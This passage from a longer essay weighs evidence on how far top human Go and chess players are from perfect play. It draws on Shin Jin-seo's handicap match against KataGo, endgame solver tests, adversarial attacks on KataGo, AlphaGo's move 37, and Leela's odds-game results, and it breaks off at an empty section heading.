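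The engine FineArt allows a more direct comparison, because professionals can challenge it online with a two-stone handicap. Morse estimates that it wins about 90% of these games, slightly less against the very best players. If the conversions from the 2005 discussion hold, a 90% winning rate is worth between 1.4 and 3.1 further stones, so professionals would need roughly three and a half to five stones in total to win half their games. Those conversions come largely from amateur play, and professionals probably make better use of each stone, which favours the lower figure. The games are also casual, with one minute per move and no serious prize money.

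In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a formal three-game series against KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin chose the handicap himself because he thought nobody could beat an engine in an even game and that three stones would favour him. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts thought even six stones might be necessary, and that many experts would have counted a single win as a success.

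| Game | Result for Shin | Points KataGo gained from a starting deficit of 18.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind by the engine's estimate | about 47 |
| 19 July | won by 4.5 points after 290 moves | 14 |
| 21 July | won by 11.5 points after 221 moves | 7 |

The last column subtracts the final margin from the starting advantage. The first figure probably exaggerates the difference in strength, because Shin took risks once he was behind. In the third game he gave up only seven points over his about 111 moves, or 0.06 points per move. Morse says none of those moves was an outright error. Shin was often giving up a little value on purpose to simplify the position. Morse said he did not believe that Shin could have kept an even game close if KataGo had received no komi, although he inferred that from the seven-point loss, taken literally, because it is less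 than komi.

Several conditions helped Shin. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. The organisers had turned down some of KataGo's settings for handicap games. In its handicap mode, KataGo uses training from games in which one copy searched more positions than the other, and it plays more aggressively because it predicts that the opponent will overlook complications. Morse thinks that in this mode KataGo would have made the second game harder for Shin and might have won it.

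Shin had also spent months studying the engine. In the second game he steered into a long standard sequence that he had memorised. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes more than 50 moves without an error, after which a quarter of the board was settled and KataGo had less room to catch up. His preparation helped less in the first game, when KataGo opened with a move that made his plans unusable, though Shin thought the move might have lost it about a point.

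Three games are too few to determine the right handicap. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game, he would win at least two of three about 3% of the time. The result is evidence that he did better, at least under these conditions, than professionals usually do against FineArt, but KataGo could still be the favourite. Shin said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he said before his first win that he had never beaten a similarly strong engine in practice with the same handicap.

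### Whether the old guesses were too low

KataGo is, by a reasonable estimate, two or three stones stronger than Shin, and perhaps somewhat more at its full settings. Like the chess engines' lead over Carlsen, this is only a lower bound on the gap between the best human and perfect play.

Morse has also estimated how far KataGo is from perfect play. He is fairly confident that the gap is less than one full stone and would be surprised if a perfect player gained more than komi in a game. He argues that the best engines can barely beat each other. Their games are decided by slips of perhaps a tenth of a point, whereas a top human player loses several points through many small misjudgements. He thinks Shin reads ahead about as well as KataGo does but cannot judge the resulting positions as accurately.

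If Morse is right, the best human player is about three or four stones from perfect play, roughly as the old anecdotes suggested. The match gives little support for the suggestion of six stones. But the anecdotes were about professionals who had never trained with a superhuman engine. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, told The Korea Times that even three stones would have been difficult if players had not spent the past ten years learning from engines. So three stones against a perfect opponent was probably too few for the players who made the guesses.

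The estimate depends heavily on Morse's figure of less than one stone, and close games between engines are weak evidence for that figure because, as in correspondence chess, both sides can share a misjudgement that neither punishes. People have overestimated game programs before. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) give the example of awari, a traditional African board game. People assumed that its two best programs were almost perfect until researchers solved the game and found that the programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of positions.

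As in chess, games between engines prove that the engines make some mistakes. Haque and colleagues point out that Black and White both win games when such a program plays itself, whereas the same colour would always win if play were perfect and draws were impossible.

### KataGo against solved endgames

Researchers cannot build tablebases for Go as they can for chess, because stones accumulate on the board and the number of possible positions doesn't shrink towards the end. But some endgames divide into small regions that cannot affect one another, so a solver can analyse each region separately and then work out the best order of moves across them. It calculates how much each move improves its own region, which is called the move's incentive. If one move has a greater incentive than all the others, it is optimal and the solver needs no further search. Otherwise the solver searches among the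 leading candidates. This method can solve puzzles with solutions more than 60 moves long.

Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo. They began with 22 difficult puzzles from a mathematics book on Go endgames. In each puzzle, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used versions of the same puzzles with clearer boundaries between regions, 126 positions from games that the solver played perfectly against itself, and 371 simpler positions derived from one of the puzzles. They counted a move as an error if it was not among the known optimal moves.

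Like Leela, KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network also judges the positions the search reaches, as Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The next table gives the error rates with and without a small search of 100 positions.

| Test set | Strong network alone | Strong network with search | Weak network with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 41.8% | 26.4% | 56.4% |
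| 22 puzzles with clearer boundaries | 38.2% | 22.7% | 59.1% |
| 126 positions from perfect games | 5.7% | 1.7% | 16.0% |
| 371 simpler positions | 0.4% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

The simpler positions often have between four and ten winning moves, while the hard puzzles have only one or two. The two networks are more than 6,000 Elo points apart on KataGo's own scale, which is based on games between versions of the program. The stronger one still fails about a quarter of the hard puzzles.

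A larger search did not reliably help. Husna and Müller raised the search limit in ten steps to 102,400 positions, and the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo switched between three losing moves throughout a search of 200,000 positions. It estimated White's chance of winning at roughly a third, although White wins with correct play. In another puzzle, it chose a winning move after a small search but switched to a losing one after a longer search. Many of the failures occurred in long corridors of nearly equal value, where KataGo often captured stones when the best move would have gained slightly more.

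KataGo then played full endgames against the solver from 120 positions that White should win by half a point. The solver won all 120 games as White, while KataGo lost 11 (9.2%) as White. An engine that errs in under 2% of such positions can lose this many games because it has to find several correct moves in a row.

These error rates don't measure KataGo's distance from perfection in points. When the correct margin is half a point, a one-point mistake loses the game, so frequent failures are compatible with Morse's estimate. The book's original puzzles were chosen for their difficulty, and the solver can handle only endgames with separable regions. But the test covers the part of the game that should be easiest to calculate. Nobody can run an equivalent test on an opening or a complicated fight, where a mistake could lose far more points.

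### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Researchers found a much larger kind of failure when they trained programs, called adversaries, specifically to exploit KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and colleagues, describes these programs. According to Husna and Müller's summary, the adversaries won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search and more than 97% when it used some search.

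The first successful attack depended on how the game ends. KataGo would pass when it was far ahead, even though this lost the game immediately. Human players normally agree on which stones are dead, meaning certain to be captured, and remove them before counting, but in these games a computer counted the board automatically. Wang and colleagues argue that this is more than a dispute about scoring, because KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and that its settings specified. Still, the defeat is little evidence of how well KataGo judges ordinary positions, and Haque and colleagues describe the flaw as a programming oversight with an easy fix.

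The second attack is harder to dismiss. The adversary creates a ring of stones around another group, and KataGo does not detect that its stones are in danger of capture. Deciding whether a group will survive is a basic skill in Go, and the mistake can lose far more than the fractions of a point that separate engines in ordinary games. Morse says people can easily understand and copy the method.

By the Elo formula, a 97% score would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo. That rating would poorly predict its results against other opponents, because it won by exploiting specific weaknesses in KataGo. KataGo's defeats also cast doubt on Regan's ceiling for chess ratings, which depends on the best engines scoring at least 25% against any opponent. The version of KataGo that faced the adversary scored under 3%, despite being far stronger than any human in normal play.

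An engine can play excellently on average and still make gross errors, because the positions it misjudges rarely arise in ordinary games. Suppose such a position arises once in 10,000 games and the engine loses 100 points each time. Its average loss is then 0.01 points per game, too small to notice in matches between engines. But an opponent who can create the position deliberately will gain the 100 points every time. Morse's estimate allows for this by assuming a perfect player who doesn't know in advance what KataGo will get wrong.

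KataGo's developers responded by training it on the positions it had misjudged. Morse says the best-known attack no longer works and that Shin did not use it in their match. He has little interest in such attacks, since further training can remove each weakness once someone finds it. But he believes many other weaknesses remain, most harder for people to understand than the ring. An adversary trained against the repaired version could search for those, so the failure of the old attack doesn't show how the repaired version would do against its worst possible opponent.

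## What AlphaGo's move 37 showed

The most famous evidence that Go can be played better than humans have played it is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. The opening post of the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* uses the move as shorthand for AI with highly effective ideas "that no human would ever consider". The move is famous because of the claims that experts thought it was bad, that it was very good, and that it therefore exposed a limit in what people had learned about the game. Later evidence supports the first claim much better than the other two.

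### The second game

AlphaGo, playing Black, made a shoulder hit, which is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players usually do this to a stone on the third line from the edge, so their own stone goes on the fourth. AlphaGo played on the fifth line, which by conventional thinking leaves White too much territory along the edge.

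Michael Redmond, an American professional commentating on the game, put the stone on his demonstration board, then took it off to check that he had the right point. A Manning textbook quotes him as saying the next day that he still didn't understand "the mechanics of it". Lee thought for 12 minutes before he replied. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo in 2015 and then advised its developers, was also puzzled at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the 18 Black already had on the board.

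Kierulf explained part of that connection on the day of the game in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016). AlphaGo had already broken with convention at move 13, when it played elsewhere instead of extending along the bottom, and at move 15, when it made a forcing move that players normally save for much later. The shoulder hit made those earlier moves work, and Black ended up with ten points of territory in the area. Lee was a few points behind when he resigned. He said that he had never felt he was leading and that AlphaGo had played a near-perfect game (British Go Association, *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!*, 2016).

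### How AlphaGo chose the move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network gave each legal move a probability, which the search used to choose which moves to examine first. The value network estimated which side would win from a given position. Google's pre-match announcement, *AlphaGo*, says the developers first trained the program on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time, up from the previous record of 44%. AlphaGo then played thousands of games against itself and adjusted its networks according to the results. The value network learned from similar self-play games.

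After the match, Google reported that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing move 37. This figure is a prediction about human behaviour and doesn't measure the move's quality, though people sometimes mistake it for AlphaGo's chance of winning with the move. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* adds to the confusion by shortening the phrase to a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used". The figure is also a network's estimate rather than a count of actual games from that position. The network fails to predict 43% of human moves, so it could easily be wrong about how rare a very rare move is.

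AlphaGo could still choose the move because its search does not simply follow the policy network. At each step, the search explores the move with the highest priority:

priority = average value found so far + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *P* is the probability from the policy network, *N* is the number of times the search has visited the position, *n* is the number of times it has tried this move, and *c* is a constant. The second term gives a bonus to plausible-looking moves that the search has explored little.

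Suppose the search has visited a position 10,000 times and spent 9,999 of those visits on a move to which the policy network gave a probability of 0.5. The bonus for that move has fallen to *c* × 0.5 × 100 / 10,000, or 0.005*c*. An untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of *c* × 0.0001 × 100 / 1, or 0.01*c*, which is twice as large even though the move's probability is 5,000 times lower. Once the search tries the move, the value network scores the resulting positions. If the scores are high enough, the move's average value rises, the search returns to it more often, and the program can end up choosing it.

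Google DeepMind (2017) credited AlphaGo's style to "a lack of preconceptions". That is only partly true of the version that played Lee, which began with human preconceptions that nearly ruled out move 37. Its search and value estimate then outweighed them.

Later programs don't need that correction. KataGo's main developer reports in *What was so great about Move 37* that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, about 2,500 times the figure for human players. He argues that nobody could find such a move by calculation alone, because it involves no critical tactics. The continuations are fairly obvious, and the hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves.

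### Later verdicts on moves 37 and 78

Stronger engines rate move 37 as good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first, then played the same point. But KataGo's developer says that the evaluation barely changes around that move, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options of about equal value.

This conflicts with DeepMind's account. In the tenth-anniversary retrospective *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls the move "decisive" and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position to win the game. The stone may well have been useful then, but the move was decisive only if Black's alternatives were clearly worse, and KataGo's evaluation suggests that they were not. KataGo makes mistakes too, as its failures in solved endgames show, but it evaluates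 the position far better than any person or program could in 2016.

AlphaGo didn't need surprising moves to beat Lee. Redmond reviewed the match for the American Go E-Journal and found nothing he would call original in AlphaGo's play in the first game, which it also won. He called it "just plainly strong".

Lee also played a surprising move in the fourth game, which he won after losing the first three. On move 78 he wedged a white stone between black ones near the centre of the board. Google estimated that this move also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo replied badly. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79 and that the estimate collapsed only at move 87.

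The search rule may explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for the wedge. The search explores a move with a tiny probability very little unless it runs for a long time, so AlphaGo had probably examined few continuations of the wedge before Lee played it. A participant in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* proposed this explanation at the time.

Later analysis indicates that the wedge should not have worked. In *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero*, an amateur tested it with Leela Zero, an open-source Go program. At move 78 the program ran about five million simulated continuations without trying Lee's move. The amateur then played the wedge and let two copies of the program play on. Black's replies matched AlphaGo's until move 83, where the program chose a different point, and White did not win from there. This is weak evidence by itself, since a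 program that never tried the wedge might also miss White's best follow-up.

However, other analyses agree. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo still gives Black a comfortable lead after the wedge. Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo* likewise says that study with much stronger programs suggested the tactic should fail. A participant in the Leela Zero thread recalled some professionals pointing out a refutation during live commentary.

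Move 78 also shows that the 1 in 10,000 figure is weak evidence about the limits of human thought. A human played move 78 under match pressure three days after move 37, and Google rated the two moves equally improbable.

### Why expert agreement does not prove a ceiling

Professionals, drawing on centuries of inherited study, had been trained to regard a shoulder hit like move 37 as wrong, but AlphaGo showed that it was playable. People conclude from this that agreement among experts may reflect shared habits and does not prove that they have found the best possible play. Ke Jie made a much stronger claim after AlphaGo defeated him in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that not one human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go".

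One good counterexample is enough to show that experts can agree on a mistaken rule. But Go professionals had not claimed to play perfectly, and commonly guessed that they would need a handicap of about three stones against a perfect player. Experts who agree can also be close to perfect play, as Marion Tinsley's record in checkers suggests. Judging how close they are requires separate evidence, such as results against a stronger player.

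Move 37 doesn't provide that evidence. If other moves were about equally good, a player who followed the old convention in that position would have lost almost nothing. Following a mistaken rule loses points only when the rule forbids a move that is better than every move it allows. Better evidence of habits that hurt professionals' play comes from early 2017, when an improved version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against professionals. KataGo's developer says that in many of those games, engines rate the human's position as already very bad by the end of the opening.

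Human play was already changing before AlphaGo. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to one of AlphaGo's successors. The share of human moves that matched the program's rose slowly for most of that period, then steeply after such a program became public in 2017.

Even where people did play worse than they could have, they may have lacked knowledge rather than ability. Fan Hui saw the point of move 37 within seconds of it being played. If missing knowledge explains most of the gap, people should catch up after studying the engines' better moves. A gap that persists after years of study would suggest a limit on what human players can do, or at least on what they can learn in a career.

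### How much professionals learned

Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that professionals were copying an early corner invasion that AlphaGo favoured, but were not clearly winning consistently with it. One possible reason was that they did not know how best to follow it up.

Larger data sets show a clear improvement in professionals' decisions. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million decisions by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo generated 10,000 game patterns for each decision, 58 billion in total, and the study compared the winning chances after the player's move with those after KataGo's best move. After adjusting for differences between individual players, it found that decision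 quality changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply once superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. This move should come later as records accumulate, because players have more earlier games to repeat, but after 2016 it began to come sooner. The next table gives their estimates of how the quality of these novel moves changed, measured on their quality index relative to an ordinary move before the superhuman programs.

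| Type of move | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves used to be worse than ordinary ones, but the gap has shrunk from 0.61 to 0.09, which fits the idea that players had been leaving good moves untried. Only one move per game counts as novel by this definition, however. At 60 moves per game, the improvements in the table imply that novel moves directly account for only about 3% of the total gain. Their indirect contribution could be larger, since an early departure from precedent changes every position that follows.

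Memorised engine moves don't explain the whole improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose between moves 21 and 50 as well, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any earlier game. Players also responded better when their opponent was the first to deviate from the engine's recommended line. These tests suggest that professionals learned to judge unfamiliar positions better. However, move quality was measured with KataGo, and players were studying with similar programs. If KataGo and those programs share an error, a player who adopts it will appear to improve.

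*Computers and chess masters* summarises two other studies that help explain the cause. Choi and colleagues found that move quality stayed fairly stable until a free engine became available in early 2017. It then improved by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The other study used a natural experiment in which professionals serving in the Korean army had no access to the engine. They did not improve significantly, while their peers did. The soldiers presumably also knew about AlphaGo's victory, so training with an engine seems to have mattered more than the news that better play was possible.

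KataGo's developer also thinks practice mattered most. He doubts that new opening patterns help people much, because a small advantage in the opening rarely survives the larger mistakes players make later. He thinks engines help more by giving players fast, reliable feedback on their own errors.

So missing knowledge explains part of the gap, but the levelling-off suggests it doesn't explain all of it. Even Shin Jin-seo, after almost ten years of training with engines, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo. KataGo's developer says professionals can occasionally outcalculate the best engines in sharp tactical fights, but nobody outplays them through better judgement of long-term advantages. Engines develop this judgement through far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. A human with unlimited time might acquire it too, but a player has only one career, so knowledge that takes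 several lifetimes to learn limits them much as a lack of ability would.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers have also tried to extract new ideas from a chess program and teach them to people directly. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call move 37 a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had, and they looked for similar examples in AlphaZero's chess.

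They started with the internal activity of AlphaZero's network, the list of numbers it computes for each position. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had rejected. They then looked for a direction *v* in that space of numbers such that, at each step *t*,

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*)

where *z*⁺(*t*) is the network's activity along the preferred line and *z*⁻(*t*) is its activity along the worse one. Among all directions that meet the condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours simple directions that use few of the numbers. Such a direction represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases and the rejected plans do not. When the plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

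Most of these directions would be useless or already familiar to chess players, so the researchers kept a concept only if it met two conditions. Examples of it had to help another AI program learn to play similar positions, and it had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human games. A comparison based on 17,184 positions had suggested that such concepts might exist, because AlphaZero's games produced a wider variety of activity in two of the network's later layers than grandmasters' games did.

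In one of the resulting puzzles, most players would capture with a rook and continue attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first row and starts slowly moving pieces to the other side of the board. This plan gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve puzzles of this kind, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried further puzzles. All four improved, and their comments suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) conclude in the preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* that AlphaZero may have knowledge that human players lack but can learn.

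The result shows that some of the gap in chess consists of ideas that people can learn, but it is weak evidence of how much. Four players are a very small sample, some of their improvement could come from getting used to the type of puzzle, and success meant agreeing with AlphaZero. The researchers also filtered out any concept they could not teach to another program, so the grandmasters would not have seen the ideas in AlphaZero's play that are hard to teach.

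### From Go to science

Google wrote in its report on the 2016 match that similar technology could find solutions in other fields that people "don't necessarily see". Hassabis repeats this in his retrospective and argues that move 37 was a sign that AI was ready for real scientific problems. His main example is AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 learned to predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins. DeepMind later published a database of predictions for all 200 million proteins known to science, which over 3 million researchers now use.

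AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can be useful in science, but it doesn't repeat move 37's lesson about expert habits. The opening post in *What was so great about Move 37* points out that no human experts had spent their lives predicting protein structures by eye, as Lee had spent his on Go. The program filled a gap in human ability without overturning an expert consensus. Another of Hassabis's examples, an AI system for generating scientific hypotheses, was impressively fast, but it reached the same idea about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing.

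The method also carries over more easily to some fields than to others. AlphaGo could play any number of games against itself, and each one ended with a clear winner. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that uses AlphaZero's methods to prove mathematical statements, gets similarly clear feedback because a computer can check whether a formal proof is correct. Testing a hypothesis about a disease may take years of experiments, so a program cannot improve by trial and error nearly as quickly in that field.

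Hassabis writes that true invention would require an AI system to create a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just find a new strategy within it, as AlphaGo did with move 37. Creating a game has no final score to train on, and people would have to decide whether the new game was worth playing.

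## Playing perfectly and beating an imperfect opponent

Perfect play guarantees the best result a player can force, but it doesn't always take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Handicap games, known as odds games, show how much exploiting mistakes matters in chess. The stronger player starts without a piece and has to win from a position that is almost certainly lost against perfect play.

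### Perfect players with different results

If chess is a draw with perfect play, a player with a complete table of results could choose at random among the moves that keep the draw and never lose. Almost every opening move probably keeps the draw, so this player would be as likely to push a pawn at the edge of the board as one in the centre. It would get into passive positions until only a few moves kept the draw, and then it would play one of them. Stockfish would face so little pressure that it might rarely lose.

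A second player could use the same table but let Stockfish choose among the drawing moves. This player would also be perfect but would probably win far more often.

An opponent-aware player gives up the guarantee and chooses the move with the highest expected score against the opponent it actually faces:

expected score of a move = sum over all replies of (probability of the reply × expected score after it)

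Suppose a quiet move keeps the draw, and the opponent has a 4% chance of blundering into a loss after it. The quiet move scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × ½, or 0.52, on average. Another move, a trap, loses to one reply and wins against all others. If the opponent has a 40% chance of finding that reply, the trap scores 0.60, even though it is a mistake in theory. It scores 0.10 against an opponent who finds the reply 90% of the time, and 0 against a perfect opponent.

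The theory of perfect play gives even less guidance to a player who is losing. No move can worsen the value of a lost position, so every legal move counts as perfect. An engine can choose the moves that delay checkmate longest, but those are not always the hardest to play against. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *When do brains beat brawn in chess* complains that Stockfish's king often runs away from the action in lost endings. This delays the mate but makes the win easier for a person because the king no longer helps the defence.

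### The missing-queen argument

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses odds chess to argue that superhuman skill cannot overcome a large enough disadvantage. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and, following Larry Kaufman, the value of a pawn at about 200 Elo points. It estimates that playing without a queen would reduce AlphaZero to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" it. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 scores about three points in a thousand games against one rated 2500. Counting the queen as the usual nine pawns would put AlphaZero at 1700 instead, which doesn't change the conclusion.

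Nobody played that match, but *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes a similar experiment at a much lower level. Its author, titotal, a casual player who put his rating at about 1100, played Stockfish 14 at the strongest setting on Lichess, where it thought for one second per move. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gave him about one chance in 1.3 million.

| Stockfish's missing pieces | titotal's results |
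|---|---|
| Queen | lost 1 game in 10 |
| Two bishops | won about half |
| One rook | first draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later |
| One knight | lost every game |

His plan was to avoid large blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. On the beginner's scale, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Without its queen, Stockfish starts with 30 points to the human's 39, so the human has 30% more material. If the players exchange all their knights and bishops, the totals become 18 and 27, and the human has 50% more. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

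A rook was a much smaller advantage for titotal, because it starts in the corner and usually enters the game late. He was in effect playing the opening with equal material, and by the time the rook became useful, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference. The results for two bishops rest on only a few games, and he had dozens of attempts to learn how to play with the extra rook. But he clearly succeeded at queen odds, and he still won easily when he gave the engine more time.

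Commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* mainly objected that Stockfish is a poor test of what a stronger player can do without a queen. Gwern, a writer on AI, pointed out that developers tune engines for ordinary chess, not for games that begin without a queen. Stockfish also assumes that its opponent will reply well, so it avoids a trap that a strong player could refute, even when a player rated 1100 would fall into it. Several commenters predicted that an engine trained to exploit human mistakes would do far better. They had some evidence from human play, because Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, had deliberately given up his queen early in a long series of fast online games and still reached a 2500 rating on Chess.com.

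### Engines built to give odds

Leela Chess Zero's developers and community soon tested that prediction, beginning with a setting called contempt. Sadler, a British grandmaster, explains that a user can specify that the opponent is, say, 400 points weaker, and Leela will search for correspondingly sharper play. Sadler found that in odds games, creating and keeping tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the side giving odds often has to accept an even worse position, for example by sacrificing extra pawns.

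Contempt worked less well when more pieces were missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the ordinary networks evaluated some positions as if a missing bishop were still on the board, and so neglected the pawn weaknesses its absence created. This supports the objections that ordinary engines have little training in odds games and that they assume good replies.

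The developers then trained a Leela network on games at knight odds against an engine that imitated strong human players. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the network scored 83% against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, in an unofficial match at 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. The best earlier engine result against grandmasters at knight odds and that speed was Komodo Dragon's 33%, from 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches against other opponents.

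The search also had to change. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured how Leela's score at queen odds against a fixed opponent changed as Leela's search grew larger.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search got worse after 800 positions because it found better replies for the opponent than the opponent would have found. Suppose the opponent can answer a trap with a natural move that loses or a difficult one that refutes it. Of the search's first 100 visits to that position, 70 might go to the natural move and 30 to the refutation. As an ordinary search continues, a growing share of its visits goes to the refutation, until the trap looks worthless and the engine abandons it.

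Joshi's search fixes the proportions once it has visited the opponent's position a set number of times. If the limit in the example were 100, the search would keep trying the natural reply 70% of the time, however badly that reply turned out. It still improves its own side's moves, so extra calculation goes into exploiting the opponent's mistake instead of finding the opponent a better reply. Joshi reports that the change gained Leela's odds bots about 150 Elo points against people online. If the percentages in the table count draws as half a win, the improvement at 800 positions is consistent with that, at about 160 points.

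The same assumption can weaken an engine's play in an even game. Joshi had copies of Leela play each other in ordinary chess and lowered the limit, so that each copy treated the other as weaker. Most games between copies using ordinary search were draws. At the lowest limit, decisive games outnumbered draws by more than two and a half to one, because both sides chose moves that were good against weak opponents but could be objectively bad.

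Exploiting human weaknesses explains only part of the odds bots' success. In the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman argues that a side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, since trailing 9 to 8 is better than trailing 5 to 4. This is the opposite of titotal's plan. Kaufman also says that the odds networks do far better than ordinary engines against programs that imitate people, and probably do better against traditional engines too, by a smaller margin.

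### Results against strong players

The strictest test at a slow time control took place at a Jerusalem chess club on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games in which Leela gave rook odds. The human players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and earned prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to a dozen games at once. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

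That score is 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which the Elo formula converts into a rating lead of 155 points. The opponents' average rating was 2166 on the scale of the International Chess Federation (FIDE), so Leela's performance rating was 2321. Most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings, so 2321 may be too low. Against the titled players, Leela's performance rating was 2417. It did better against stronger opposition partly because it is set up to play an opponent good enough to score half the points at these odds. When its position is poor, it often allows a draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger players decline.

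Every human who won scored at least 97% for accuracy on Lichess, which calculates the score by comparing a player's moves with an engine's. Some players who started with an extra rook scored 90% to 92% and still lost. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, Leela usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until a serious human error made the game close, then won through the human's smaller errors. The humans won their five games by simplifying into winning endings.

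In blitz, which allows only a few minutes per player, rook odds were not enough for most of the world's best players. The next table compares results at different handicaps.

| Handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 83% |
| Knight | Nakamura | blitz | 88% |
| Rook | Jerusalem players | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 71% |
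| Rook | top-50 grandmasters | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 75% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 68% |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 41% |
| Queen | Nakamura | bullet | 50% |

The grandmasters in the top 50 had an average rating of 2714. Leela won 39 games against them, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. These games probably overlap with Nakamura's rook-odds match. Kaufman reports that Leela won that match 9.5 to 4.5, even though Nakamura had White in eight of the 14 games. After losing 14–2 at knight odds, Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more. The Spectator's *Man and machine* also covered the knight-odds match.

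Giving up a queen for a knight was closer to the limit. Kaufman's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. The bot scored more than 86% in the first 300 or so games, so Kaufman gave players an extra second per move. More than 400 games followed at that speed before Xiong, an American grandmaster with a peak rating over 2700, won the prize. He scored 20–14 in total, despite a losing record on his first day. The next best result was 25–32, by the International Master Felix Xie.

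Most of these figures come from the people who build and run the bots, but the Jerusalem games are public and the prize gave strong players a reason to try hard. Data from ordinary players are less reliable. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which collects their results on Lichess, warns that people who start winning often stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing may continue out of curiosity. In one rating band, a single user had played more than a thousand games.

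### Why thinking time matters so much

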